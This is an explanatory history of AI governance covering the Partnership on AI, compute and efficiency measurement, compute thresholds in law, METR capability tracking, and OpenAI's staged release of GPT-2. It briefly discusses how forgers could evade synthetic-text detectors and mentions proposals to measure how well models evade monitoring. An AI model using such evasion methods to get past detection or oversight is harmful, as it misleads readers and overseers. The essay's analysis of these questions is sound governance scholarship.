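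In 2025 companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy 47%. That year's list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM, but not Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI. The ACLU is still a partner, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which joined in 2017, are no longer listed, and neither are Baidu and Access Now. Helen King of Google DeepMind joined the board in 2025, and in October that year the Partnership set up an advisory council of outside experts, partly to support its independence. By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners and was building a website to track what governments and companies do after international AI summits, according to the Partnership on AI (2026).

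OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a separate body to set AI safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The idea came from Hassabis. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

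Ito had heard a similar idea in 2018, when the hedge fund manager David Siegel proposed a body like FINRA for search and social media companies. Ito answered that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups, and gave the Partnership as an example. Siegel replied that industry paid for FINRA but that FINRA was not an industry group. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it, whereas a standards body without government backing would need its members' consent to punish them.

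## Measuring AI progress for policymakers, 2018 to 2022

The Partnership on AI could do little without its members' consent. Meanwhile, some of the labs' policy staff were developing measures of AI progress that required less consent and would let governments see how fast the field was moving. They could take the data from published research papers, as long as companies kept publishing the details.

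The teams treated measuring AI progress as policy work because officials can't respond to a trend they haven't noticed. Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, who had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic, made the argument most fully in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They listed technologies that had caught governments unprepared, including facial recognition and deepfakes, and argued that officials could have seen them coming because the research had been under way for more than a decade. Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they consulted experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow.

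### How OpenAI counted compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez produced the best-known number in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They named three drivers of AI progress (better algorithms, more data and more compute) and measured compute because it is the easiest to count. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, because they thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

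OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The notes to the post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, describe two ways of estimating this compute.

The better method was to count the operations directly. ResNet, an image-recognition network, performs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as many operations as running the network. Training used 1.2 million images and went through the full set 128 times. Multiplying these figures gives about 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

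When a paper left out the details, Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute from the hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops a second. Assuming the chips did useful work a third of the time, training took 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting AlexNet's operations directly gives a similar figure, 0.0054. Amodei and Hernandez checked most of their estimates with the original researchers and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

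AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is slightly more than 18 doublings, since 18 doublings multiply a number by 262,144. At 3.4 months each, they take about 62 months, or a little over five years. This rate gives about three and a half doublings a year, or roughly 11-fold annual growth, which OpenAI rounded to tenfold.

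OpenAI compared this growth with Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double about every two years, which would have produced only a sevenfold rise. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month version of Moore's law that yielded a 12-fold rise, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. The correction hardly matters next to a 300,000-fold rise. Even if the AlphaGo Zero estimate were three times too high, the doubling time would be about 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

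Amodei and Hernandez included only well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate how much. They were therefore measuring the experiments that used the most compute, not AI research as a whole. They also listed important results that had used very little, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Training that paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, so an official who watched only for huge training runs that year would have missed it.

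The post urged policymakers and researchers to start addressing safety and malicious use right away. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. The addendum also suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI researchers, because some kinds of research were becoming too expensive for them.

### Efficiency

In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020), Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how the compute needed for a fixed task changes as algorithms improve. They trained networks newer than AlexNet, mostly from open-source code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

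By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's performance than AlexNet had needed in 2012, which means the requirement halved roughly every 15 to 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made a given amount of compute about 11 times cheaper. Together, on these assumptions, the two savings cut the cost of matching AlexNet nearly 500-fold.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" suggested that only a few rich organisations could reach the frontier, while its "AI and Efficiency" suggested that many others could soon afford what the frontier had achieved a few years earlier. A government worried about who can afford a dangerous capability therefore needs both measurements. OpenAI compared compute to money, which economists adjust for inflation, except that a unit of compute buys more each year instead of less.

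Hernandez and Brown had only a handful of data points from a few tasks. Progress was faster on some tasks than on others. In translation, a transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. They acknowledged that their method can't capture progress when an ability first appears, because a new algorithm may turn an impossible task into one that is possible but needs a lot of compute. They also did not count the failed experiments that come before a successful training run.

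Another problem is that some algorithms save almost no compute on a small training run but a great deal on a large one (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). AlexNet is tiny by current standards, so efficiency gains at its scale may be a poor guide to gains at the frontier. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle how much this matters.

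OpenAI promised to keep tracking efficiency in public and invited other researchers to send in results. In April 2020 it created an online repository for this, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*. As of January 2025, the repository had not changed since 1 June 2020, and Brown had co-founded Anthropic. A company that tracks a trend as a public service can stop whenever its staff move on to other work, which is one argument for giving the job to a statistics office.

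### The AI Index

While he worked at OpenAI, Clark was also one of the organisers of the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that gathers data on AI research, investment, jobs and policy. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) lists both affiliations for him. The Index's sponsors included OpenAI, Google and the consultancies McKinsey and PwC. Stanford's name gave the data some distance from these companies, but not complete independence.

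Mishra, Clark and Perrault reported on a workshop that the AI Index held at Stanford in October 2019 for more than 150 experts. They drew six problems from its 40 or so talks: how to define AI, how to measure technical progress, how to use data on publications, and how to measure economic effects, social effects and the risks of systems already in use. The first problem makes many of the others harder to solve, because nobody can count AI companies, AI jobs or public spending on AI without deciding what AI is, and researchers used different definitions.

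Several speakers described how a measurement can mislead. The economist Susan Athey warned that improving a short-term measure can work against the long-term result people want. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts objected to claims that AI had reached "human-level performance" when a system had only scored well on a narrow test. He pointed out that a system that had done well might no longer come up with "Santa Claus" if "Father Christmas" were changed to "Father Chrostmas". Rachel Thomas observed that people tend to measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters.

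Thomas's remark applies to compute, which Amodei and Hernandez chose partly because it was easy to quantify. Being easy to quantify doesn't make compute a bad measure, but policymakers are likely to use it for more than it can support because the alternatives take much more work.

### A monitoring service for governments

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI themselves, and to do so continuously. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement over time. Governments would monitor both the effects of systems already on the market and new capabilities in research.

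In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems varied in accuracy by gender and skin type, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to become routine, so that companies could expect the next versions of their systems to be tested too.

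They proposed six uses for the results:

- checking whether systems on the market comply with regulation, and go on complying after updates;
- publishing rankings, for instance of the fairest systems, so that companies compete to improve;
- setting common standards for assessing a system's impact;
- comparing countries' strengths in AI;
- directing research funding to neglected problems;
- giving early warning of risks and opportunities.

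The early warning system relied on tracking compute. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that a language model's potential for benefit and harm was directly related to the compute used to develop it. Officials who knew where companies were using large amounts of compute would therefore know who was likely to produce a powerful system. They cited OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Anthropic's policy researchers examined that predictability and its limits in 2022.

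In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they did not want governments to seek more access to companies' internal information than an ordinary customer could get, although they allowed for some private sharing about security threats. This limit made the proposal easier to accept, and Clark's employer was one of the companies it would have covered. It also meant that the early warning system depended on companies choosing to disclose how much compute they used. Other researchers had already proposed in 2020 that outside auditors check such figures.

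They also suggested starting with small pilot projects tied to particular policy needs, because a measurement office with no link to decision-makers would produce figures that nobody used. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would probably fund measurement schemes that served their own commercial interests. They feared that companies would also shape the new European rules on assessing risky systems and end up able to "mark their own work".

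Britain went further than the proposal in 2023, when it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before release. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, still called for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It warned that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing, which is close to what worried Whittlestone and Clark five years earlier.

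### Whether the trend lasted

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published two months after OpenAI's post, considered where tenfold annual growth in compute would lead. OpenAI had itself written that cost would eventually limit the trend. It estimated that the hardware used for the largest training runs of 2018 cost several million dollars to buy. If compute kept growing tenfold a year, that cost would reach trillions of dollars in six years, or about seven if chip prices halved every two years. OpenAI put annual worldwide spending on hardware at $1 trillion. It claimed only that people shouldn't be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

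Researchers disagree about when growth in training compute slowed. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 3.4-month doubling had largely continued up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A later reanalysis of results up to mid-2021 put the doubling time since 2012 at 6.2 months, or slightly less than fourfold growth a year. The answer depends a lot on which models are included.

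By 2026, growth in the compute used for the largest training runs had clearly slowed. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. If the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months from late 2017, they would have reached around 5 × 10³² operations by the end of 2026. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. Even a run ten times larger than that would be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the old trend would have reached.

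AI progress did not slow down when the 2018 trend did, so the trend was a misleading measure of how fast AI was improving. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, at roughly the time when labs began relying more on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

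### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators nevertheless found compute useful, because a developer can calculate it before training starts but cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

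The efficiency research had already shown that a fixed compute threshold would miss more capable models as algorithms improved. If algorithms everywhere improved as quickly as they did on AlexNet's task, a legislature would have to cut its threshold tenfold about every four and a half years to keep catching equally capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point in December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude, that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

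The disclosure also worried people who want countries to limit AI by treaty. backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, thought it was bad news for any agreement that relies on inspectors finding large clusters of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the largest ones, and that the most dangerous abilities might still take 10²⁶ operations or more. Nesov's point seems right, but it supports a compute threshold only while those abilities require that much computation.

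Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used in a single training run, which leaves out the compute a lab uses to try out ideas, most of which never become a product. Regulatory thresholds on training runs leave it out too, so regulators may have been counting the wrong compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model in which software progress depends on both researchers' labour and experimental compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli estimated that AI's share falls below half once the growth in experimental compute is taken into account, and concluded that rules restricting research compute look more attractive.

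### Measuring what models can do

The alternative is to measure abilities directly. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's 3.4-month figure is similar only by coincidence, because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

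This measure has the weakness that Potts and Thomas described in 2019. Its tasks have checkable answers, and models are worse at work that calls for judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported.

The labs have also proposed measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He suggested that labs agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's figures and several objections, mainly that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*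 (2026) reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

Jared Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper that Whittlestone and Clark had cited for the link between compute and impact. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research, and Kaplan has not abandoned it either. But Anthropic now wants to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much of the work of developing AI is done by AI. It also wants to let independent evaluators into the labs.

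### Who chooses the yardstick

The chart in "AI and Compute" (2018) made compute look decisive, which suited OpenAI because it would soon need a great deal of money to buy compute. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following year. The post also ended with a recruitment notice. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and OpenAI made them easy to check by publishing its calculations and listing counterexamples. It also recommended more public funding for academics, which did not obviously benefit OpenAI.

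Anthropic's position in 2026 is harder to assess. A threshold of 10²⁵ could cover more of its own models, and McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is more efficient. Anthropic seems to be arguing against its own interest, but the claim also advertises its efficiency shortly after its shares went on sale to the public, and outsiders can't compare it with other labs' figures. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez could estimate compute from published papers. IT之家 noted that the big labs now generally keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so the method behind the 3.4-month doubling estimate no longer works for the most important models.

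Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses. Outside evaluators would verify the figures.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and could state its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

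## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In 2018 AI companies still published most of their research, often with the code, but some of OpenAI's policy staff were already asking whether companies should publish less. They raised the question in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that Brundage and Clark wrote with 24 others. A year later they had a chance to test an answer with GPT-2.

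### The malicious use report

Much of the earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI was about machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Malicious use is a different problem because the bad intention comes from a person. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He found the phrase "malicious use" in a 2016 post by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow, who thought malicious use was the most important issue in AI safety.

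Brundage, Clark and their co-authors used the term "malicious use" for any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They pointed out that the same system can often serve good and bad ends. A program that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

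The report's discussion of how quickly AI spreads mattered most for GPT-2. An attacker may struggle to pay for hardware, but software and scientific findings are much easier to get. Researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, and they often publish their source code. The co-authors therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay a finding for security reasons. They left the question open and warned that limiting the spread of a dangerous development would probably be difficult.

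They also wrote that openness is not a "binary variable". Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, took up the point and listed the stages between a bare idea and a ready-made product, including pseudocode, a detailed paper, the training data and the trained model, and a lab can stop releasing at any of them.

### The decision inside OpenAI

Soon after the report, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was publicly making that argument at the time.

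An unnamed senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane how the company came to apply it to GPT-2. During 2018, people around the company tried the model and showed each other what it wrote. Some advised against releasing it before the American midterm elections that November. In December or January, the employee generated fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results for colleagues, noting which ones had come out on the first attempt. These alarmed people much more than the earlier samples had.

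The employee said that OpenAI also withheld the model partly as a symbol, to show that a lab could depart from the default. He thought that if researchers did not start changing their habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to frame the subject first.

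Most of the research on GPT-2's risks came after the decision. In April a member of the policy team alarmed the same employee by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough evidence to make good choices about the larger versions.

### Four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It also published a paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the training code, the 8 million web pages of training data and the weights of the larger versions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing messages.

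On subjects that came up often in its training data, the full model produced reasonable text about half the time. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it was not sure that withholding it was the right decision. It hoped that fewer organisations would publish an equivalent straight away and that the field would have more time to discuss the problem.

OpenAI first called this a staged release in May, when it released the second version, which had 355 million parameters. Earlier, it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI said the new version was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. It had also considered how much human help the model needed to write coherent text, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts thought might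 be happening that OpenAI could not observe. At the same time, it began sharing the two largest versions with selected researchers.

The third version, with 774 million parameters, came out on 20 August. OpenAI began its announcement by reporting that people often believed synthetic text, that software had trouble detecting it, and that coordination between labs was difficult but possible. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a copy of the largest version.

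On 5 November OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It said that people found the model's writing only slightly more credible than the third version's, that the weights would help researchers working on detection, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also wanted to finish the staged release so that other developers could study it as an example. By then larger models were available elsewhere, and the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

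### How OpenAI looked for harm

In its final report on the release, OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse a language model into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might act from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier covered people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The top tier covered skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments.

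Staff monitored online forums where people in the lower tiers might discuss their plans. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mainly after the press coverage in February, but those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by May. Monitoring forums was much less likely to reveal anything about governments, so OpenAI also relied on what outside experts could infer.

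For the rest of its evidence OpenAI turned to four research groups:

- Cornell University studied whether people believe what the model writes.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use it.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect the model's writing after further training on specialised text.

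The partners signed agreements that barred them from sharing the model or using it outside the approved project. OpenAI published a template of the agreement for other labs to use. In August, OpenAI judged both staged release and these partnerships worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review.

OpenAI chose the partners and had to approve their projects, so the review was not independent. It published results that made its model look dangerous, but it had less reason than most companies to hide them, because it had cited danger to explain why it was holding the model back.

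### Can people tell?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found news stories written by GPT-2 credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. According to the final report, about 66% of readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, while stories from the two larger versions did about as well as real articles, at around 75%.

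The researchers picked out the better samples, as a propagandist probably would, so these figures are a poor guide to how credible the articles would be if a program posted thousands of them without anyone reading them first. Readers may also find an article credible without being persuaded by it.

A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of each model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI used the small gap between the last two to justify releasing the full model. But the gap between the first two was more than three times as large, so if credibility was the right measure, releasing the 774-million version in August was riskier.

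### Can software tell?

OpenAI first tried a simple detector that looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. It distinguished the writing of GPT-2's smallest version from human writing with 88% accuracy, but was only 74% accurate for the largest version. OpenAI built a better detector by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model, and it caught about 95% of the largest version's text.

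OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because people write most of the text on the internet. Suppose that one post in a hundred on a website is synthetic and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four in five of the posts it flagged would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten.

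A detector's accuracy also depends on how the user generates the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program then picks one. If the program picks only from the most likely words, the text is unnaturally predictable and easier to spot. A forger can lower detection rates by choosing another method or by training the model further on a particular kind of writing. OpenAI published its detector anyway, while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

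The Middlebury researchers tested a more specific threat by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors did poorly on this text, though they could give an expert grounds for suspicion. The study showed that an extremist group could do this, but not that any group wanted to, or that a shortage of written propaganda was holding any of them back.

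OpenAI ran its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias and listed its findings in a short document published with the model. It described these tests as incomplete.

### Who waited and who didn't

Delaying GPT-2 would work only if others who could build it also waited, and several did. Hugging Face trained its own version and said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but withheld the weights, a decision the senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

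In May, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model much like GPT-2 but designed to write fake news. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online. He had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, but the access OpenAI offered did not include the weights or the largest version, and did not let his team change how the program picked words. So they built their own model, and in September they released the largest Grover to everyone.

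In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had hardly used the tools before. Clark called him and explained the misuse risks in more detail, mentioning Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy accepted the argument but still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that the field needed to learn to let a cautious lab take its time. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

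Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were the first to publish a rough equivalent of the full model. They did so on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had written that nobody had. They too had wanted access to GPT-2 and not got it, and had emailed some of its developers for technical advice without getting a reply. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style.

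Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers and Salesforce all used Google's cloud computers. Google gave Leahy computing time that he valued at $43,000, and gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth, most of which they thought they had wasted. Gokaslan believed that Google wanted people to publish research done on its own chips instead of NVIDIA's. He said the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power. Yet in January 2020, researchers in another part of Google withheld the weights of their own chatbot model while they weighed its risks.

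Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full model.

### The objections

Many researchers thought the announcement was a publicity stunt. OpenAI was raising money and moving away from being purely a nonprofit, and it had briefed journalists before other scientists. Shevlane thought any lab's warning about a model would sound like a boast, because the novelty and power that make a model dangerous are much the same qualities that earn it scientific credit. His interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried and also wanted to shape the story, which fits Clark's account of the press strategy.

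Some critics argued that GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward. One mocked OpenAI on Twitter for treating it as dangerous when it had beaten the previous record on a test called WikiText-103 by only 0.8. The test measures perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word, and GPT-2 had lowered it from 18.3 to 17.48. But on LAMBADA, another test in OpenAI's announcement, which asks for the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. Neither test measures how well a model writes fake news stories, which is what OpenAI was worried about.

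Others said there was no point in holding GPT-2 back because anyone could copy it. An assistant professor at New York University estimated that a capable person working alone could do so in a month or two. The replications partly supported this view. A good copy took six months to appear, and most of the copying depended on a company willing to donate the computing. But Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000, which a serious criminal could afford.

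The most substantial complaint was that OpenAI had hurt the people best placed to find defences. Zellers thought withholding such models was the greater danger, since adversaries would build them anyway and researchers would have no defence ready. His own project, Grover, supported him to some extent, because it was good at detecting the fake news it wrote. Another researcher replied that nuclear weapons had not become easier to defend against as more people got them. Shevlane asked Zellers why giving everyone a machine gun and a bulletproof vest would not make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it wouldn't, but said researchers should still have the guns.

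This suggests that OpenAI could have compromised by giving many more researchers access without releasing the model to the public. It mostly failed to do this, working with only four partners. Zellers and the Brown students built their own models partly because OpenAI had not let them study GPT-2 properly, so its caution with researchers sped up the copying it was trying to delay. OpenAI's staff had reason to be cautious, since any of those researchers could have leaked the weights. They also pointed out that machine learning experts knew nothing about how disinformation might bring down a government in East Africa, which was why they consulted specialists. In 2020 OpenAI avoided the trade-off between access and leaks by offering GPT-3 through an API.

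Three Salesforce researchers argued in a separate paper that developers should not be the ones to hold back, because a model's effects depend on what people do with it after its release and scientists can't be expected to restrain themselves. They estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting a similar model to a new task cost about $3. Members of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in cost. They reasoned that if anyone can adapt a published model for a few dollars, the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to influence what happens.

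Salesforce also wrote that it had sought outside views from the Partnership on AI instead of governing itself. It had consulted the Partnership's staff, not the companies and charities that belong to it. The staff did not recommend a release. They gave Salesforce a list of questions, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

### No evidence of misuse

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no malicious code, instructions for misuse or actual cases of it. Critics could take this as proof that the danger had been imaginary, while supporters could say that the caution had worked.

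The evidence is too thin for either conclusion. OpenAI mainly monitored public forums, where governments would have no reason to disclose their plans. Its detectors weren't accurate enough to find synthetic text in the wild, so successful misuse would have looked like ordinary writing. For most of that period, the public had only the weaker versions. OpenAI could reasonably say that low-skilled people had not abused the small models on a noticeable scale. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable.

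The years after November 2019 are a better test of whether OpenAI was right to wait, because anyone could then download the full model. No great wave of GPT-2 propaganda is known to have followed. This suggests that the danger was smaller than some people feared, but it does not show that the delay was a mistake. In February 2019 nobody had tested whether readers would believe the model's stories or whether software could detect them. The delay gave researchers time to gather some of that evidence, but most had to wait up to nine months for a model that many of them wanted to study.

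### The argument in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI published a post on its approach to safety that attributed its handling of GPT-2 to outdated thinking. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI argued that if AGI were to arrive in one sudden leap, developers could prepare for it only by treating the weak systems of the day with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected AGI to arrive gradually, and preferred to release systems, watch how people used them and improve the safeguards.

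Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months earlier, objected on X that no part of the release had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with the company's current approach. He also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

Brundage had helped to plan the release, so he was defending his own work. Shevlane's interviews from 2019 to 2021 are useful because they predate the quarrel. They support one part of OpenAI's 2025 account, that staff saw GPT-2 partly as practice for more dangerous systems. The senior employee spoke of "discontinuous jumps in capability", although he seems to have meant the jumps from one model to the next. But he also described fast, continuing progress that would require new habits within about five years, which is not a theory that AGI would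 arrive suddenly. Brundage's account is also slightly oversimplified, since OpenAI did not commit to releasing GPT-2 in stages until May.

Brundage was more worried that, in the post, OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would otherwise keep shipping. The staged release of GPT-2 shows why that standard would be hard to meet. OpenAI had nine months, four partners and a model that was already spreading, and it still could not find out with any confidence whether anyone was misusing it.

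Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance research group at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so gradually. The GPT-2 releases came close to meeting that condition, because each version was two to three times the size of the one before. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2 model.

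## Competition, safety and cooperation between developers, 2018 to 2019

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gained time because Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and a few others also chose to wait, and they gave up little by doing so. OpenAI's staff were also considering a harder case, in which several companies are close to building something enormously valuable and each fears that another will build it first.

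### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be worked out case by case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

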